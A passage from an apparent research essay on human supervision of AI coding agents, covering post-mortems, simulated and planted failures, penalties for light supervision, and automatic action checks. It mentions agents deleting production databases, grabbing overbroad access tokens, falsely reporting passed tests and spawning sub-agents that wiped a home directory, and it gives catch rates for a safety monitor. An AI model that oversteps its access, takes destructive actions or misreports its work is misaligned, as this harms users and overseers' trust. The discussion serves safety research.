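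Messages that include a remedy may also be better in other ways, so Bigsby and Albarracín looked separately at 19 comparisons in which researchers experimentally varied the information about the remedy. Frightening messages with a remedy did much better than frightening messages without one, or with one described as ineffective (*d* = 0.79). In 13 of the 19, the better message also included encouragement, but the other six gave a similar result (*d* = 0.73). Only one study varied encouragement by itself, so there is little evidence that encouragement adds nothing.

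Some theories predict that people who feel threatened and see no way to protect themselves will try to control their fear instead of the danger. On average, fear appeals without a remedy still helped a little. But 80% of the messages concerned health, and the effects were much smaller for driving (0.13), safety (0.16) and the environment (0.06) than for cancer (0.55). Warnings about coding agents may be more like the first three.

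### From concern to behaviour

Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues tested how two kinds of notification affected the security behaviour of 2,024 internet users in five European countries (*Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges*). One gave advice on reducing the risk of a cyberattack, such as logging out and using a secure password. The other described what could happen to people who took no precautions. Both led to more secure behaviour, but the advice worked significantly better. According to an OECD summary, the advice alone did as well as the two together, so describing the consequences seems to have added little.

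In a related report, van Bavel and Rodriguez-Priego's *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages*, 5,065 people made a purchase in a mock online shop. Telling them which steps would reduce their risk made their behaviour more secure. The two papers may share participants, since they cover the same five countries.

Concrete warnings may also work better than abstract ones. *The Effectiveness of Abstract Versus Concrete Fear Appeals in Information Security* (Schuetz, Lowry and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. In a summary of the work, Schuetz and colleagues report that concrete messages increased fear and actual compliance, not just the intention to comply.

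Intentions can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Response efficacy messages produce stronger passwords* (2025), only messages that combined encouragement with information about what works increased people's intention to adopt strong passwords. Yet information about what works led to stronger passwords than encouragement did. After four weeks, neither had a clear effect on behaviour.

Evidence from developers is indirect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who were more worried about agents were no more likely to use safeguards. Whether readers change their agent's permissions is therefore a much better test of an incident report than whether they say it alarmed them. A team could measure this a month later by comparing readers with developers who did not read the report.

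### How long a story stays in mind

Stories seem to last longer in memory than statistics. In the experiments behind *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), people read either a statistic summarizing many reviews of a product or a story about a single review, then guessed whether a randomly chosen review was positive. A column republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, gives early figures for 984 people. The statistic moved their beliefs by about 20 percentage points at first and 5 a day later, while the story moved them by 18 and then 12.

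A day later, a single review influenced people more than a summary of many reviews did, so a lasting impression isn't necessarily accurate. Stories lost this advantage when people had read many similar ones. A developer who has read ten reports of agents deleting databases may find it hard to tell them apart.

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that followed people for between a day and six months. Stories had a small advantage over other messages at first (*d* = 0.14) and about the same advantage later (0.16). The stories' effect may still have faded, because the gap between two messages can stay the same while both fade. Stories also had a small advantage in later behaviour (0.15), based on only four studies.

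A developer's own safe sessions can weaken the influence of a disaster story even if their memory of it stays just as strong. Suppose a developer who has had no catastrophes reads about someone else's, and the story comes to mind 100 times as readily as any one of their own sessions. Suppose also that they choose how to supervise the agent by recalling ten outcomes, as in the small-samples model. After 100 safe sessions, those ten would almost always include the disaster. They would include it 61% of the time after 1,000 sessions and only 18% after 5,000.

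### Writing a useful post-mortem

A post-mortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and what the team changed afterwards. Here is an invented one that only alarms:

> Last night our coding agent deleted the production database. Two years of customer records vanished in seconds, and none of us slept. Be careful with these tools.

A more useful version would explain how it happened and what would have prevented it:

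> Last night our coding agent deleted the production database, and none of us slept. It used an access token we had created for managing web addresses, but the token could also delete storage. We kept our only backups alongside the database, so we lost those too. We have replaced the token with one that cannot delete anything, and we now copy backups to a separate account the agent cannot reach. When we ran the same command on a test copy, our provider refused it. We also restored the test data from a backup in 40 minutes.

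"Be careful" gives the reader nothing specific to do. They might read every command closely for a week and then stop. A reader of the second version can check that afternoon what their agent's tokens allow and where their backups are. The final two sentences provide response efficacy information by showing that the new token and backups work.

The second version could help even if fear has no effect, because it teaches something useful to any developer who didn't know that backups can disappear along with a database. It still includes the sleepless night, since emotion raised felt risk in the vaccination experiments, but most of its detail is about the cause and the fix.

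If the team knows how often such incidents happen, it should include the rate. The RIETI column recommends presenting statistics when people are about to decide, and stories when they will decide later. A company could therefore use the full account in training and show the rate on the screen where a developer turns off permission checks.

### When a frightening story does harm

A dramatic story can distract developers from duller problems that waste more time. In the worked example, catastrophes waste an average of 3 minutes per session. If the agent also makes an ordinary mistake in 1 session out of 20, and each takes 90 minutes to fix, those mistakes waste an average of 4.5 minutes per session. A developer who responds to a story about a deleted database by checking only for deletions would miss the larger loss. They might also overlook a leaked login token, which can do serious harm without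 making a dramatic story.

Fear can also make people avoid something useful. In the first experiment of the 2011 vaccination study, people who read more stories about adverse events were less willing to get vaccinated. *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives*, a systematic review, attributes 12% of the variation in perceived risk to the number of such stories. A developer who gives up coding agents after reading about a disaster would show the hot-stove effect without having suffered a loss.

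In the 2013 study, a disclaimer warning readers about this bias made the posts less influential. A similar note on a post-mortem might prevent some overreaction, but it could also reduce the caution the post-mortem was meant to encourage. It may be better to say who is at risk, so that developers whose agents cannot reach live systems know they don't need to change anything.

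## Simulated failures

Most developers have only read about catastrophes such as a lost database. Simulated failures, which are staged failures or planted dangerous requests that cause no harm, could give them some experience of their own. There are three quite different methods. A sped-up simulation shows years of outcomes in a few minutes, so that a rare loss has time to occur. Failure training makes an automated system go wrong while people are learning to use it. A planted test puts a fake danger into someone's ordinary work to see whether they catch it. Evidence that one method works is little help in judging the others.

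### Years of outcomes in a few minutes

Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, call experience "kind" when it is a valid guide and "wicked" when it misleads. A developer's record without failures is usually wicked, because it leaves out the outcome that matters most. Hogarth and Soyer tested whether kind experience helps people with problems that are hard to understand from a description, by asking participants to answer seven well-known probability puzzles with and without watching simulated outcomes one after another.

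One such puzzle is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, though many people think it makes no difference. Anyone who plays 50 rounds is likely to notice the advantage, and even participants who knew little about statistics gave accurate answers after watching simulated outcomes. A short simulation is enough to show this pattern because switching wins two rounds in three, but a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 sessions is much harder to show.

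A simulation doesn't always make people more careful. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared ways of explaining an investment's risk. People who sampled simulated returns judged the risk more accurately than people who had only a description, and they also invested more in the risky option.

Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016), in *Description and experience*, found that experience made investors more cautious. They gave 200 people an imaginary €100 to divide each month between a savings account and a fund that followed the Spanish stock market from 1999 to 2013, with the dates disguised. Half the participants invested through the earlier years. The other half saw those years only as a price graph and began investing later. In each half, some people's history included the crash of 1999 to 2002, and other people's history started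 after it. Lejarraga and colleagues then compared how much everyone put into stocks over the same final 73 months:

| How people learned about the earlier years | History included the crash | History started after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| By investing through them | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| From a graph | 37.1% | 38.1% |

People who had invested through the earlier years put an average of 24.6% of their money into stocks, compared with 37.6% for people who had seen a graph. Living through the crash itself lowered the share by 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Seeing it on a graph made almost no difference. In a second experiment, with 161 people, Lejarraga and colleagues turned the price history upside down so that it began with a boom. People who had lived through the boom later put 24.8% into stocks, compared with 16.2% for those who had started investing after it. Seeing the boom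 on a graph again had no clear effect.

The two results may differ because of what people experienced. Kaufmann and colleagues' participants had no money at stake in the simulation, while Lejarraga and colleagues' participants bore every monthly gain and loss. Stock prices fall often, and Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that these frequent losses made people cautious. A developer who supervises lightly instead gets a small gain in nearly every session. A simulation that faithfully replayed those sessions could easily make the developer bolder.

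### Simulations in medicine

Odette Wegwarth and colleagues have run some of the few trials that checked what people did months after a simulation. The trials were about strong opioids, which doctors often prescribe for chronic pain despite little evidence that long-term use helps. In the simulation, people pressed a play button and watched benefits and harms among 100 patients change over 12 months. The researchers compared this with a "fact box", a table of the same figures.

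Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues (2022), in *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats*, randomly assigned 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists to see either a simulation or a fact box. Nine months later, doctors who had seen the simulation reported prescribing strong opioids to about 2 fewer patients in every 100 than doctors who had seen the fact box. Before the trial, they had prescribed them to between 22 and 27 in every 100. Both formats had improved the accuracy of the doctors' numerical estimates of benefits and harms by about the same amount.

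Wegwarth, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Simulated-Experience and Descriptive Formats on Perceiving Risks*, tested the same formats on 300 patients who had been taking strong opioids for at least three months. Among those who answered again nine months later, 15.3% of the simulation group and 7.3% of the fact-box group said they had stopped taking the opioids. But the fact box had produced more accurate estimates.

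These results are encouraging, because developers who underweight a rare loss may need more help with their choices than with their estimates. But all the behaviour is self-reported, and nearly three in ten doctors and about a fifth of patients did not return for the follow-up. The harms were also common enough to appear among 100 patients, so the trials cannot show whether a simulation works for harms a hundred times rarer.

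*Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text* (Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues, 2023) did include rare harms. It studied 1,255 unvaccinated adults in Germany who were undecided about the COVID-19 vaccine. They received figures for 100,000 vaccinated and 100,000 unvaccinated people, either through a simulation or as text, including possible side effects such as heart inflammation in young men. Afterwards, 32.6% of the simulation group judged the balance of benefits and harms more favourably than before, compared with 18.0% of the text group. Intentions to get vaccinated improved for 19.5% of the simulation group and 15.3% of the text group. The simulation group had started out more negative about the vaccine, so it had more room to improve.

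Seeing a rare harm in a simulation didn't put people off something with larger benefits, which is reasonable for a vaccine. It also means a company shouldn't expect a simulation to frighten developers if most of what they see is time saved.

A broader review, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024), is less encouraging. It covered 181 studies of graphics about health risks, only 24 of which used animation or interaction. Some of these simulated experience. In one, people spun a dial as often as they liked to see how a treatment might turn out. In another, they clicked on squares to see which hid a person with the disease. Compared with a still picture of the same risk, such simulations did not improve people's knowledge, recall or sense of the risk, and often left their intentions unchanged.

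Some simulations worked better than numbers alone, but Ancker and colleagues point out that the benefit may have come from adding a picture. The opioid trials have a similar weakness, since they compared an animation with a table. A test for developers should include a still picture of the same simulated losses, because there is no reason to build the animation if the picture works as well.

### How long a simulation has to run

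In the worked example, 1 lightly supervised session in 10,000 destroys 500 hours of work. A faithful simulation of one developer's year of 1,000 sessions therefore has a 90% chance of showing no catastrophe, and most people who watched it would add a second clean record to their own. Even after three simulated years, 74% would have seen no catastrophe.

By the rule of three, a simulation needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of showing at least one catastrophe. At one session a second, that takes more than eight hours to watch. Showing many developers side by side is quicker, and a designer can work out how many are enough. The table gives each simulated developer one year of light supervision:

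| Simulated developers | Catastrophes on average | Chance of seeing none | Chance that light supervision saves time overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Almost zero | 0.02% |

With 100 developers, a viewer is almost certain to see a catastrophe, but about one viewer in eight would still see light supervision save more time than it loses. With 1,000 developers, hardly any viewers would see that result. Those 1,000 developers save about 33,000 hours and lose about 50,000.

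A simulation that shows 1,000 developers on one screen with a running total looks a lot like a graph, and seeing a crash on a graph hardly affected the investors in Lejarraga and colleagues' study. A simulation can feel more like experience if each button press stands for one developer's whole year. About nine in ten presses then show a gain of 33 hours, and the rest show a loss of about 467 hours. Thirty presses take a minute or two and have a 95% chance of including at least one loss.

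Larger units also suit the way people seem to remember outcomes. Under the small-samples model, someone who recalls ten simulated sessions has a 0.1% chance of recalling a catastrophe, compared with 63% for someone who recalls ten simulated years.

Grouping sessions into years makes catastrophes easier to see in the simulation without changing their odds. Making catastrophes more common than they really are, so that everybody sees one, would have the same visual effect, but it would overstate the risk, and people might stop believing the simulation if they found out.

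The simulation still needs a value for *p*, which nobody has published. Its designers could let developers run it at several rates. With 1,000 developers and a rate of 1 in 100,000, light supervision would lose about 5,000 hours and save 33,000, so it would be the better choice. At 1 in 1,000, it would lose 500,000 hours. Trying several rates would show developers how much the best choice of supervision depends on a number they don't know, which may be more useful than a precise simulation based on one guessed rate.

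### Practising with automation that fails

A sped-up simulation teaches people how often something goes wrong, while failure training gives them practice at catching it. J. Elin Bahner and Dietrich Manzey studied failure training at the Berlin Institute of Technology with a simulated process-control system. An automated aid raised an alarm when it detected a fault and proposed a diagnosis, but it was sometimes wrong.

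A person using an automated aid makes an omission error by overlooking a fault the aid didn't flag, and a commission error by following a wrong recommendation from it. Grigorev made both when he overlooked the overwritten state file and then accepted `terraform destroy`.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid. During training, some of them experienced faults that the aid missed, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who experienced the misses later relied less on the aid's alarm and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted its diagnoses as much as the others did, and made as many commission errors.

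In a companion experiment, Bahner, Manzey and a colleague exposed people to wrong diagnoses during training. These people later checked the aid's recommendations more thoroughly, but not always thoroughly enough. In both experiments, people became more careful about the kind of failure they had experienced. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect that practice with one kind of failure will protect people from another. However, Bahner and colleagues had only 24 participants, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

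Two years later, Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice uncritically. Given Manzey's own results, it seems too strong to say that training never helps, but their conclusion is easier to accept if it means that training never removes the problem.

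For coding agents, failure training could take place on a disposable copy of a real project. A trainer might stage several failures that have already happened to somebody:

- The agent asks to delete "duplicate" resources, but its list includes the live database.
- It unpacks an old archive over a file that a later command depends on.
- After a login error, it finds an access token with far wider powers than the task needs and starts using it.
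- It reports that all the tests passed, although it had skipped the ones that failed.

Practising only with deletion requests would be like practising only with wrong diagnoses. The developer might read the next deletion request closely and still miss an overwritten file. To test whether the training carries over to other failures, a trainer could leave one type of failure out of the practice and use it in the final test. A comparison group should read about the same failures without practising, as in the Berlin experiment, because developers might improve just from learning that such failures happen.

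After training, developers return to hundreds of sessions in which nothing goes wrong. If they underweight rare failures because they recall only a few recent outcomes, a good day of training could lose its effect within months. This is the main argument for simulating failures during ordinary work rather than in separate training.

### Planted tests in screening

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, so planting extra ones should help. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested several ways to reduce these misses, and most failed. The one that worked was a short burst of searches in which targets were common and people learned after each search whether they had been right. When they went back to long stretches with rare targets and no feedback, they kept the lower threshold for reporting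 a target from the burst.

A developer could do something similar at the start of the day by judging 20 permission prompts, half of them dangerous, and seeing the answer after each. But Wolfe and colleagues withheld feedback during the long stretches, which isn't possible at work. Each time an approved command runs without trouble, the developer gets feedback that approving it was fine. The effect of a burst might therefore fade sooner than it did in the laboratory.

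Airport security uses a different method, called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns right after responding that the object was fake. This makes targets less rare throughout the day and gives supervisors a record of which fake threats each screener misses. It is hard to know how much this improves the detection of real weapons, because airports have no count of those that screeners miss.

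### What phishing exercises achieve

Fake phishing emails are probably the planted test most office workers know. The employer sends a harmless email that imitates an attack, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining what they should have noticed.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization to different kinds of phishing training or to none. Over eight months, the organization sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.

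One likely reason is that most people spent very little time on the training page that appeared after they clicked. For some kinds of training page, people who completed more sessions were more likely to fall for later emails. This doesn't prove that the training hurt them, because people who click more often also see more training pages.

Phishing exercises differ from Wolfe and colleagues' bursts in ways that could explain the weaker result. The tests came about once a month, and people who ignored the email got no feedback. Those who clicked got an explanation while trying to do something else. A planted permission prompt could come more often and give everyone feedback in one or two sentences. But developers are also busy, and they may close the explanation just as fast. The hospital result is the best available reason not to assume that planted tests will work.

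### A trial of planted requests

Nobody appears to have tested whether planted requests can train developers. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used a fake dangerous command that never ran, but it measured refusals and did not try to improve them. A training trial could use the same technique.

Suppose a developer has asked an agent to speed up a slow set of tests. Partway through, a prompt asks for permission to clear and rebuild the database, and the address in the command is the address of the live one. The tool that displays permission prompts has made this request up. Whatever the developer answers, the tool discards the command, and the agent never learns about it. The developer's answer brings up a short message straight away:

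> This was a test, and nothing ran. The command would have erased the live database. The address after "host" shows which database it would have changed.

The tool then displays the agent's real request. Developers who refuse the fake command should also see the message, partly so that they don't spend time investigating the command.

The trial needs a stated frequency, such as one test in every 400 requests. A developer who makes 40 requests a session and works 20 sessions a week would see about two tests a week, or 24 in twelve weeks. Developers would know the frequency but not when the next test would come.

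A comparison group would read the same 24 explanations at the same pace, without being tested. After twelve weeks, everyone would get one planted request of a kind that had not appeared before. The main result would be the share of each group that refused it. The researchers should also record how often people refuse harmless requests and how long they take over each prompt.

The trial needs more developers to detect a smaller effect. If 14% of the comparison group refuse the final request, as in Anthropic's experiment, about 240 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 24%. Detecting a rise as small as the 1.7 points in the hospital study would take about 6,900 people per group.

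Refusing fake requests is only a stand-in for preventing real losses. Measuring real losses would be harder, but a large company might be able to do it. If catastrophes happen once in 10,000 sessions, a twelve-week trial with about 2,000 developers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Detecting a 10% reduction would take more than 60,000 in each group. A smaller trial that measures refusals would do for a start, as long as nobody reports its result as a reduction in deleted databases.

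### False alarms

Planted requests could make developers too suspicious. But in the earlier signal-detection example, a developer approved 96% of dangerous requests by acting as if danger were ten times rarer than it is.

If planted requests bring that developer back to the best threshold, 2.64, the developer approves 74% of dangerous requests instead. On average, this saves 40 seconds a session in avoided catastrophes and wastes 20 seconds on extra false alarms, so it is worthwhile. But if planted requests push the threshold down to 1.64, the developer approves only 36% of dangerous requests and stops about two harmless ones a session. Avoiding more catastrophes would then save 1.8 minutes a session, but the false alarms would waste 4 minutes.

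If a trial reported only refusals of dangerous requests, the second outcome would look like the greater success. Ideally, the explanation after each test would help developers tell dangerous requests from safe ones (raising *d′*), not just make them refuse more often (lowering the threshold). This is a good reason for each message to name the detail that revealed the danger.

### Learning to recognize the tests

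Developers may learn to spot the tests without getting better at spotting danger. If every planted request mentions a live database, or has nothing to do with the task, they will soon recognize the tests. The final request in the trial guards against this because it is a new kind, but the tests also have to vary during the twelve weeks and fit what the agent is doing. Some dangers are very hard to fake in a single prompt. Grigorev's loss depended on an archive unpacked several steps earlier, so a similar test would need a staged sequence of actions.

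A worse problem is that developers may mistake a real danger for a test. With 1 test in every 400 requests and 1 real danger in every 400,000, tests outnumber real dangers by 1,000 to 1. If a developer assumes an alarming command is a test and approves it to get rid of it, the assumption would nearly always be right, but about one time in 1,000 the command would be real and would delete the database. The instructions therefore have to make clear that developers should refuse any command they suspect is a test, and the tool should count every approved test as a miss, whatever reason the developer gives.

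After a developer wrongly approves a simulated command, a message such as "Nothing ran" could reassure them in the same way as a near miss that looks like a success. Describing what the command would have destroyed makes the mistake look more like a disaster that almost happened. In earlier research, seeing a near miss that way led people to take more precautions.

### Resentment and consent

People dislike being tricked at work, particularly when the trick is cruel. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy apologized to its staff for a phishing test that promised them a $650 holiday bonus. A fake request to delete a database is less personal, but a developer under deadline pressure may still resent getting one twice a week.

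Resentment of the tests is unusually risky with permission prompts, because developers can escape the tests by turning off permission checks. A company could then report that refusals had improved among the developers who still saw prompts, while those it had annoyed were running agents with no checks. To avoid this, researchers should analyze everyone in their original group and count anyone who has turned off checks as having approved the final request.

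Developers should agree to the tests beforehand and know roughly how often to expect them. This need not spoil the results, since they still can't tell when a test will come. Airport screeners also know that they are tested with fake weapons. Managers should see only team-wide results, because reporting individual scores would give developers a reason to refuse anything doubtful just to protect their score. Leaving the trial should also be easy, and take less effort than switching off the prompts.

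Even a successful trial would apply only to developers who still see prompts, and those who stay in auto mode see few. If one prompt in 400 were a test, a developer who saw only a few prompts a week would get a test less than once a year. More frequent tests would fix that, but with one test for every ten real prompts, a developer might reasonably wonder whether the prompts were meant to test developers or to protect the database.

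## Frequent small costs and limits on what agents can do

Planted requests can only train developers who still see permission prompts. A company could instead make light supervision slightly inconvenient most of the time, or limit what the agent can do so that a careless approval does less harm.

If developers choose by recalling a few past sessions, a small, frequent inconvenience should influence them more than a severe, rare one, because they will usually recall the frequent one and miss the rare one, however severe it is.

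### Frequent costs compared with severe ones

*On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with a four-player game. In each of 60 rounds, a player could act responsibly and earn nothing, or act recklessly for a 98% chance of gaining 1 point and a 2% chance of losing 60. Acting recklessly lost an average of 0.22 points a round, and players could see the odds. If anyone was reckless, the responsible players faced the same 2% risk.

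Players chose the responsible option only 9% of the time. Protecting responsible players from other people's recklessness made no difference. But when players also lost 1.2 points for every reckless choice, the share of responsible choices rose to 85%.

That penalty made the average payoff from recklessness much lower and also made recklessness the worse choice more often, so Roth and colleagues added a version that separated the two effects. Reckless players lost an extra 1.2 points 95% of the time and gained an extra 24 points the other 5%. The average payoff from recklessness was now slightly higher than in the original game, yet players still acted responsibly in 60% of their choices. They seem to have responded mainly to how often recklessness turned out worse.

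In 2021 Kinneret Teodorescu, Ori Plonsky, Shahar Ayal and Rachel Barkan reported a similar result for cheating. Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* explains that participants could earn more by reporting false answers. The researchers checked a random sample of answers and fined people for the false ones. Frequent small fines reduced cheating more than rare large fines with the same average. The advantage was larger when inspections were rarer, and it disappeared when they were moderately common.

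Field evidence is mostly consistent with this. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) used speed-camera records for more than a million cars. Drivers who received a ticket sped about a third less often afterwards, and a higher fine reduced speeding little further. Erev and Marx describe a study of university exams in which some proctors delayed preparing the seating map that could later justify a harsh punishment, and instead moved students who seemed to be looking around to the front row. The move wasted about a minute of each student's time, and cheating fell.

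Ido Erev and a group of hospital researchers tried an even milder penalty at Rambam Medical Center in Haifa. Doctors and nurses in five wards agreed to politely remind one another whenever someone drew blood or inserted a drip without following the rules on gloves. For two years, observers who looked like ordinary visitors recorded what the staff did. In one ward, staff followed the rules 55% of the time before the reminders, more than 80% two months later, and about 90% in the end. Other wards improved similarly, though one started slowly because its head nurse thought gloves weren't worth the trouble.

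Staff gave only about five reminders per ward per day in the first month, and fewer later. The researchers concluded that people wore gloves largely to avoid being reminded. However, the study had no comparison ward without reminders. The researchers also showed department heads the figures each month, which could have improved behaviour by itself.

Penalties may matter more than visits from inspectors. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found larger effects from inspections that led to penalties than from those that didn't. The review's only randomized trial of enforcement found no effect.

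### A five-minute cost in the worked example

In the worked example, light supervision saves 2 minutes a session but loses an average of 3 minutes to catastrophes. Suppose the coding tool picks 60% of lightly supervised sessions at random and makes the developer spend 5 minutes at the end reading a list of everything the agent deleted, sent or changed outside the project. Light supervision then loses 3 minutes in most sessions and saves 2 in the rest.

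This cost also averages 3 minutes a session, but developers would notice it far more often than catastrophes. The table compares it with rarer, larger costs that have the same average. The last column applies the small-samples model to a developer who recalls four lightly supervised sessions before each choice.

| Cost | Share of lightly supervised sessions | Sessions in which light supervision still saves time | Choices of light supervision |
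|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60% | 40% | 18% |
| 30 minutes | 10% | 90% | 66% |
| 5 hours | 1% | 99% | 96% |
| 500 hours (the catastrophe itself) | 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.96% |

This works only if a tool applies the cost reliably. *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations in which virtual agents lost 2 points for obeying a rule and an average of 3 in fines for breaking it. The agents broke the rule 11% of the time when the chance of detection was 90%, and 54% of the time when the chance was 10% and the fine was nine times as large.

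Light supervision is harder to detect than a missing glove, because a tool can record that a prompt stayed on the screen for 20 seconds but not whether anyone read it.

### Lost time and workarounds

The added five-minute loss helps less than it appears to in the table, because careful supervision takes time too. If a developer supervises lightly in 18% of 1,000 sessions, careful supervision in the rest takes 27 hours a year. The five-minute losses add 9 hours, and catastrophes still waste an expected 9. The total is 45 hours, compared with 50 for someone who always supervises lightly and never loses the extra five minutes.

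If catastrophes happened once in 30,000 sessions instead of once in 10,000, the same scheme would use 39 hours a year to avoid losing 17. A company should therefore use the scheme only where an agent can reach something valuable.

People may also respond to a cost on one risky action by choosing a more dangerous one. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave people three options. In one version, the safe option always paid 0.6 points. The moderately risky option usually paid 2 points minus a tax, with a 3% chance of losing 20. The most dangerous option usually paid 1.5 points, untaxed, with a 6% chance of losing 20.

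With a tax of 0.4, the moderate option yielded 1.6 in most rounds, slightly more than the dangerous option. With a tax of 0.8, it yielded 1.2 in most rounds, less than the dangerous option, though it was still better on average. After the first 25 rounds, people chose the dangerous option 10% of the time under the lower tax and 49% under the higher one. The accident rate rose from 2.5% to 3.6%.

Developers can similarly choose the dangerous option of turning off every check. A company that adds five minutes to sessions in auto mode but nothing to sessions without checks could easily push developers towards turning the checks off. The riskier setting should add at least as much time.

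Some people will also need almost constant reminders. Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, reanalysed these experiments and found that about a third of participants seemed to react only to the last one or two outcomes. Under moderate or high taxes, these participants averaged 3.1 accidents, compared with 1.8 for people who gave weight to older outcomes. Under the five-minute scheme, a developer who considered only the last lightly supervised session would supervise lightly again 40% of the time.

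### Limits that do not depend on the developer's judgment

The average loss per session is *p* × *L*, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its size. Technical limits can reduce either factor, even if the developer underestimates the danger or is not paying attention.

Narrow permissions reduce *p* by preventing an agent from taking some catastrophic actions, such as deleting a database. If only 1 session in 20 needs access to live systems, removing that access from the other 19 could lower the catastrophe rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. This assumes that every session was equally risky before. The sessions that need access are probably riskier, so the rate would fall by less.

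An isolated environment, such as a disposable copy of a project, also keeps the agent away from live systems and limits *L*, since a mistake inside it destroys only the copy. But an agent that holds a production password or can send data anywhere may still do serious harm outside the environment.

Backups reduce the loss from a catastrophe (*L*) but not its probability (*p*). Suppose a team can restore its database in 8 hours, and restoring works 95% of the time. The average loss per catastrophe falls from 500 hours to about 33, or from 3 minutes a session to 12 seconds. Light supervision then saves time overall. If the team has never tested its backups and half of them fail, the average loss is about 1.5 minutes a session. The backups also have to be stored where the agent cannot reach them, because the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions both removed backups along with the database.

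Making actions reversible also limits the harm from mistakes. If a cloud provider keeps deleted databases for a week, a deletion causes a few hours of disruption instead of a permanent loss. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show more clearly which actions are reversible, which would help developers focus on those they cannot undo. But backups and delays cannot retrieve a customer list once an agent has published it.

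Written instructions cannot adequately replace these limits. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. It recommends enforcing important restrictions outside the prompt, through narrow access, isolation, checks on the agent's actions and explicit human authorization.

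### How well automatic checks work

An automatic check, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, reduces *p* by blocking actions that look destructive, irreversible or outside the task. At Anthropic, the check once stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 containers and deleting resources that hundreds of chips were using to train models.

Anthropic ran the automatic check on the same planted commands it had shown to 1,053 paid testers. The check refused 937 of the commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. The testers refused 13.6%. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, so adding their reviews to the check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

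If the 89% figure held for real catastrophes, the rate in the worked example would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 91,000. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones may be harder to recognize. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Checks can also refuse harmless actions. At Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the check is useful, but does not report how many refusals were justified.

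### The flagged-session comparison

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, mentioned earlier, found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came from accounts that allowed the company to analyse their data.

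These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not even show which mode had the lower overall rate of serious harm. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 50 in each caused serious harm that the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,100 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally dangerous.

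Developers also chose their own mode. They may have approved actions manually because they were working on live systems, where any mistake was more serious. Auto mode users may have had newer models or better-isolated projects. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the two groups could still have differed in these ways.

Anthropic could have learned more by giving auto mode to a random half of accounts before making it the default for everyone, and counting serious harm across all sessions in both groups. The groups would have been alike, including in the kinds of work they did, except for the mode they started in. The company would also have needed to find harm in unflagged sessions, perhaps by checking a random sample and asking developers to report losses.

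### When a check sends the decision back to a person

An automatic check can block an action or refer it to the user. Yan's simulated day had three groups, with 113 people in all. The first group, described earlier, had to approve or reject every action. In the second, a model approved the actions it classified as acceptable and passed the rest to the user. The third group set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

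| How permissions worked | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The model picked out all seven actions that went beyond the user's request, but it could only pass them to the user, who approved 46%. Only the difference between setting rules and approving every action was statistically reliable.

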